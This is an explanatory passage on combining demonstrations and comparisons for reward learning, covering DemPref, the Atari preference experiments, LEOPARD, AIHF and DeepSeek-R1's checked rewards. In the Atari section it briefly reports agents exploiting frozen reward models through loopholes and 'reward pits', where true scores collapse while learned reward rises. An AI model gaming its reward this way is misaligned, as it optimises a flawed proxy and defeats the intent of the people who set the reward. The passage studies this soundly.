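Bayes' rule gives the same final belief regardless of the order of the evidence. Order matters only because the robot can choose its questions, and it chooses better ones once it has some evidence. Suppose the person finds the coffee robot hard to steer, so that β is 0.5 for demonstrations and 1 for picks. The full formula, including the denominator, gives the following expected information, in bits, from each question.

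| What the robot has seen | Asking about A and B | Asking about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A demonstration of route B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| A demonstration of route A | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The robot has no reason to favour either question until it sees a demonstration. The better question then depends on which route the person took.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* generalises this into a theorem that giving the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as giving them last. The argument is that a demonstration adds the same information whenever it comes, as long as the robot didn't influence it, while questions chosen using the demonstration should be at least as informative as questions chosen without it.

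The second part is certain for a single question, because the robot picks the best one available. It is less certain for a series, because DemPref chooses one question at a time. The proof doesn't rule out that a series chosen without knowledge of the demonstrations could be better as a whole.

The first part fails if the robot can influence what the person demonstrates. Merker and colleagues' robot does this by naming a neglected feature and then asking for another demonstration, which makes the demonstration an answer to the robot's question. The theorem also measures information under the robot's model of the person, and that model is wrong if the person was neglecting a feature without the robot knowing.

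In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random rewards in each, the robot got one perfect demonstration and asked 15 questions. Results were consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came first. Leaving it out hurt results much more than giving it later, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions. So a demonstration seems worth getting even if it can't come first.

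Further simulations measured how many questions a demonstration replaces. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot learned the reward as accurately as it did with no demonstration and 20 questions for reaching with an arm, 30 for driving and 35 for landing a spacecraft. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, the older and flawed rule, so a demonstration might replace fewer questions if the questions were better.

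Three demonstrations were better than one for the spacecraft. For driving, they helped only during the first ten questions. For the arm, they were worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers attribute this to poorer demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control. The formula for the starting belief makes this worse because it adds up the features of all the demonstrations. Three demonstrations with the same flaw make the robot more confident in the flaw, so the questions take longer to correct it. A planning program produced these demonstrations, and people with a joystick could easily do worse. The researchers advise using a single demonstration.

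### A test with a real arm

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, given by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and the answers to 15 questions. The robot then trained on each learned reward in simulation and performed the task in a slightly different layout.

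People judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the robot that learned only from demonstrations, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again. Both differences were statistically significant. Many people had struggled with the keyboard, and the demonstration-only robot often did very badly. In several cases it put so much weight on avoiding the block that it didn't reach for the goal at all when the block stood closer than before.

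However, people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting, and several people complained. One also found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. Both complaints may be out of date, because faster computers would shorten the wait and this study still used volume removal to choose the questions.

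The researchers had chosen the amounts of data so that a simulated person would teach both systems about equally well. Real people taught DemPref better, which suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. The study shows that replacing four clumsy demonstrations with 15 questions helps, but it had no group that only answered questions, so it can't show whether the remaining demonstration was worth giving.

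### Reaching behaviour worth comparing

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) fitted a neural network instead. It used demonstrations mainly to get the agent to parts of a game that random play would never reach, so that clips of its play were worth comparing.

The agent first learns to imitate an expert's recordings, then learns from comparisons, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. The expert's recordings stay in the training data throughout. In one variant, the program also generates comparisons by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's clips and marking the expert's as better.

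The researchers tested this on nine games, using about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program answered the comparisons according to the game's true score. The combination beat imitation alone in seven or eight of the nine games, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. Private Eye was an exception in both counts. Adding comparisons there made the results much worse unless the expert's clips were also used as comparisons.

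Demonstrations helped greatly in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations made no clear difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played it rather badly. The extra comparisons also hurt performance in Breakout. The expert never used the game's best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall, so these comparisons trained the reward model to prefer mediocre play.

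A fifth of the demonstration recordings, usually a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This figure seems to count only the time spent on comparisons. The expert's four recordings of Beam Rider last about 44 minutes in total, while 3,400 comparisons at three to five seconds each would take about three to five hours. If the other games were similar, demonstrations would still save time when the playing time is included, provided that someone who can play well is available.

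Real annotators did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to help, but their choices created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent could keep collecting learned reward by repeating something pointless. Demonstrations were a better way to show the agent where to go.

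The demonstrations did not protect against a faulty reward model, though. The researchers took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their true scores collapsed while their scores under the reward model rose. In the original runs, new comparisons had closed such loopholes as they appeared.

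### Ranking demonstrations with everything else

The Atari method uses demonstrations mostly to train the agent, and its reward model learns from them only in the variant with extra comparisons. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) train the reward model on all the data at once. Their method, LEOPARD, treats every piece of feedback as a partial ordering, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. A comparison orders two clips. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done, and bad demonstrations, which show what to avoid, rank below it.

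Suppose the coffee robot has tried routes A and C. The person demonstrates route B as a good example and route G, which crosses the power cable, as a bad one. Then B ranks above A and C, which both rank above G. This ordering doesn't determine whether A is better than C, but asking the person to compare them could.

To turn an ordering into a probability, LEOPARD treats each trajectory as a pick from a menu that contains it and everything ranked below it:

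$$P(\text{ordering}\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{j\,\text{below}\,i}e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

The loss sums the negative logarithm of this probability over all the orderings and adds a penalty on rewards that jump from one step to the next, because such rewards make training harder. Learning from good demonstrations no longer requires a sum over every possible trajectory, because the agent's own attempts serve as the other options. Like other methods that always rank the expert above the agent, LEOPARD penalises the agent for improving once it outperforms the expert, though comparisons between the agent's own attempts can counteract this.

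If the total loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, the learned reward is guaranteed to put every ranked pair in the right order. To reach that total with 256 comparisons and nothing else, the model would have to give the recorded answers an average probability of about 99.7%. People who make mistakes don't produce data that consistent, and a model that fitted their mistakes so closely would be worse.

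### What a mixture is worth for the same effort

Combining demonstrations and selections should work best when each quickly provides information that the other provides slowly or not at all. In the corridor with ten objects, each with its own unknown penalty, suppose that a demonstration takes as long as two comparisons. The person can steer well past nine of the objects but can't control how the robot passes the tenth. One demonstration then gives about 4.2 bits, all about the first nine, and one comparison about the tenth adds another 0.47. Together these take as long as three comparisons. Learning as much from comparisons alone would take ten, and more demonstrations would never reveal the tenth penalty. If the person could steer past all ten objects, the comparison would add nothing to what a demonstration already covers, and the case for combining them would be much weaker.

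Brown and colleagues tested mixtures of comparisons and demonstrations in four simulated tasks: a running cheetah, a walk along the edge of a cliff, a lunar landing and a four-legged walker. They first found how many comparisons, or how many good demonstrations, LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. The mixture used half of each amount. For the cheetah, the options were 512 comparisons, eight demonstrations, or 256 comparisons and four demonstrations. The table gives the average true reward after training, over 16 runs with different random seeds. The cliff averages leave out a few runs in which the agent fell off very often.

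| Method and data | Cheetah | Cliff | Lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
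| Deep IRL, good demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Deep IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Deep IRL is a version of maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network for the reward, and the table shows its best settings for each task. LEOPARD made far better use of the mixture than the usual sequence of IRL followed by comparisons. The usual sequence did worse in every task than spending the whole budget on demonstrations, so a mixture doesn't help if the second stage erases what was learned in the first.

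Even for LEOPARD, the case for combining comparisons with good demonstrations is modest. The combination beat the better single source for the cheetah and the cliff, but both leads were smaller than their standard errors. For the lander and the walker, good demonstrations alone did better. A stronger argument for the combination is that it never failed badly, whereas agents that learned the cliff task from comparisons alone scored about −1 for each of the 250 steps, which is what they would get by staying safe and never reaching the goal. Someone who doesn't know in advance which source will fail may reasonably use both.

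Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones worsened results in three of the four tasks. The exception was the cliff task, where a bad demonstration shows the one mistake that matters. The bad demonstrations came from agents trained to minimize reward, so they were very different from the careless near-successes that Tian and colleagues want robot reward models to learn from.

The budget was equal only in that LEOPARD learned about as well from one demonstration as from a set number of comparisons, ranging from 32 for the cliff to 128 for the walker. At three to five seconds each, 128 comparisons would take a person six to eleven minutes. Someone who could demonstrate the task would probably need much less time for a single demonstration, but hardly anyone could steer a four-legged robot joint by joint. Programs produced all the data, so the experiment can't show how many comparisons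 one demonstration would be worth if people provided both.

The missing experiment is fairly simple and would give three groups the same amount of time, with one group demonstrating, one comparing and one doing both. The robot arm study had no group that only compared, and the Atari experiments added demonstrations without removing any comparisons.

### One reward for language models

Developers of language models have usually trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second, as with InstructGPT. The second stage uses the demonstrations only through the reference policy in the distance penalty.

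Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes data, because demonstrations also carry information about the reward. They analyze the sequence in a case with only a few possible answers. In that case, imitation amounts to learning one reward from the demonstrations, the comparisons give a second, and the distance penalty makes the final policy behave as if its reward were the sum of the two.

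Suppose seven of ten demonstrations use route B and the rest use A, and the person picks B over A in seven of ten comparisons. Each dataset implies that the person chooses B 70% of the time. With λ = 1, adding the rewards learned from each dataset doubles the reward gap between the routes, so the final policy takes B 84% of the time. Fitting one reward to all 20 observations gives 70%.

The difference matters more when one dataset is small. Suppose 700 of 1,000 demonstrations use B, but the person happened to pick A in two of only three comparisons. The sequential method adds the two rewards as if they were equally reliable, and its policy takes B only 54% of the time. Fitting both datasets together gives 69.9%, because three noisy comparisons barely change an estimate based on 1,000 demonstrations.

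The argument is sound if the goal is to reproduce the person's choices. But if B really is better, a policy that takes it 84% of the time improves on the person, and improving on the demonstrations is a major reason to use comparisons. Weighting by quantity is also a mistake when the demonstrations are plentiful but poor. The joint method uses a number, *w*, to set their weight, so whoever chooses *w* has to judge how good the demonstrations are.

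In practice, the method, called AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), alternates between two steps. It trains the language model on the current reward, and then adjusts the reward *r* to increase

$$w\,\big[r(\text{demonstrated answer})-r(\text{model's own answer})\big]+\log\sigma\big(r(\text{picked})-r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

averaged over the data. The first part is the contrast between expert and model that other demonstration-based methods use, and the second is the ordinary comparison loss. With *w* = 0, the demonstrations drop out of the reward and the method becomes standard RLHF.

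In one test, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, then scored the results with a separate reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, joint training scored 1.17 and sequential training 0.71. With 10,000, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. Doubling the comparisons raised the sequential score by 0.19 but the joint score by only 0.02, which fits the claim that demonstrations can make up for scarce comparisons.

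A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations averaged 59.5% on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Training it further with DPO raised the average to 63.2%, while joint training from the same starting point raised it to 64.8%. So most of the gain came from using comparisons, and a smaller part from using the demonstrations again.

Zeng and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial repeats these experiments' test of the reward models, measuring how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

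| Reward model learned from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Nearly all the improvement is in reasoning. On chat, the demonstrations made the reward model slightly worse. One possible reason is that a wrong step in an argument is wrong wherever it appears, so comparing an expert's reasoning with the model's own is informative. Comparing chat answers may be less informative because they can differ in many ways that don't matter to people.

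Li and colleagues also tested simulated robots, where joint training did much better than sequential training. The data made this likely. For the cheetah, the demonstrations scored about 11,600 on average, the preferred clips 9,400 and the rejected ones 7,200. A reward model fitted only to the comparisons had no examples of behaviour as good as the demonstrations, so it was unlikely to improve an agent that already imitated them. Joint training avoids this problem, but so would sequential training that collected new comparisons as the agent improved.

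These experiments test how best to use two existing datasets, not which one to collect. In the tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, a language model had written the demonstrations and GPT-4 had judged the comparisons, so the results don't show whether an hour of a person's time is better spent writing or judging. They also don't show whether people's own judgements, with their inconsistencies and disagreements, would combine with demonstrations as well.

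### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a language model can learn without demonstrations or selections. If a maths problem has a known answer, or code has to pass a set of tests, a program can check the result and reward the model directly. Zeng and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025.

The reward can be very simple. In a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 by other researchers, an answer gained 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong format. It gained another 2 points if it was correct, lost 1.5 if it was wrong, and lost 2 if it was missing or unreadable. An answer in the right format therefore scored 3 if it was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong.

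The checker's designers specify the reward directly, so there is no hidden reward to infer and no selection rule to get wrong. But the checker rewards only what they wrote into it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model trained purely on checked rewards, solved problems well but wrote badly and sometimes mixed languages within an answer. Its reward did not discourage this, because a correct answer scores the same however hard it is to read.

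DeepSeek-R1's early training used rewards based on checked answers to build up its reasoning, and the final stages used demonstrations and preferences to improve its writing. This division is sensible because correctness is easy to check in mathematics and readability is easy for a person to judge. The results don't show how much demonstrations and preferences each contributed, because the final stages used both.

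The same division would work for the coffee robot. A sensor could check whether the cup arrived and how full it was, so nobody would need to demonstrate or judge either. The person would still have to provide the value of *k*. If the designers relied on the sensor alone, the robot would take route A past the laptop whenever it could do so without spilling, however much the person minded.
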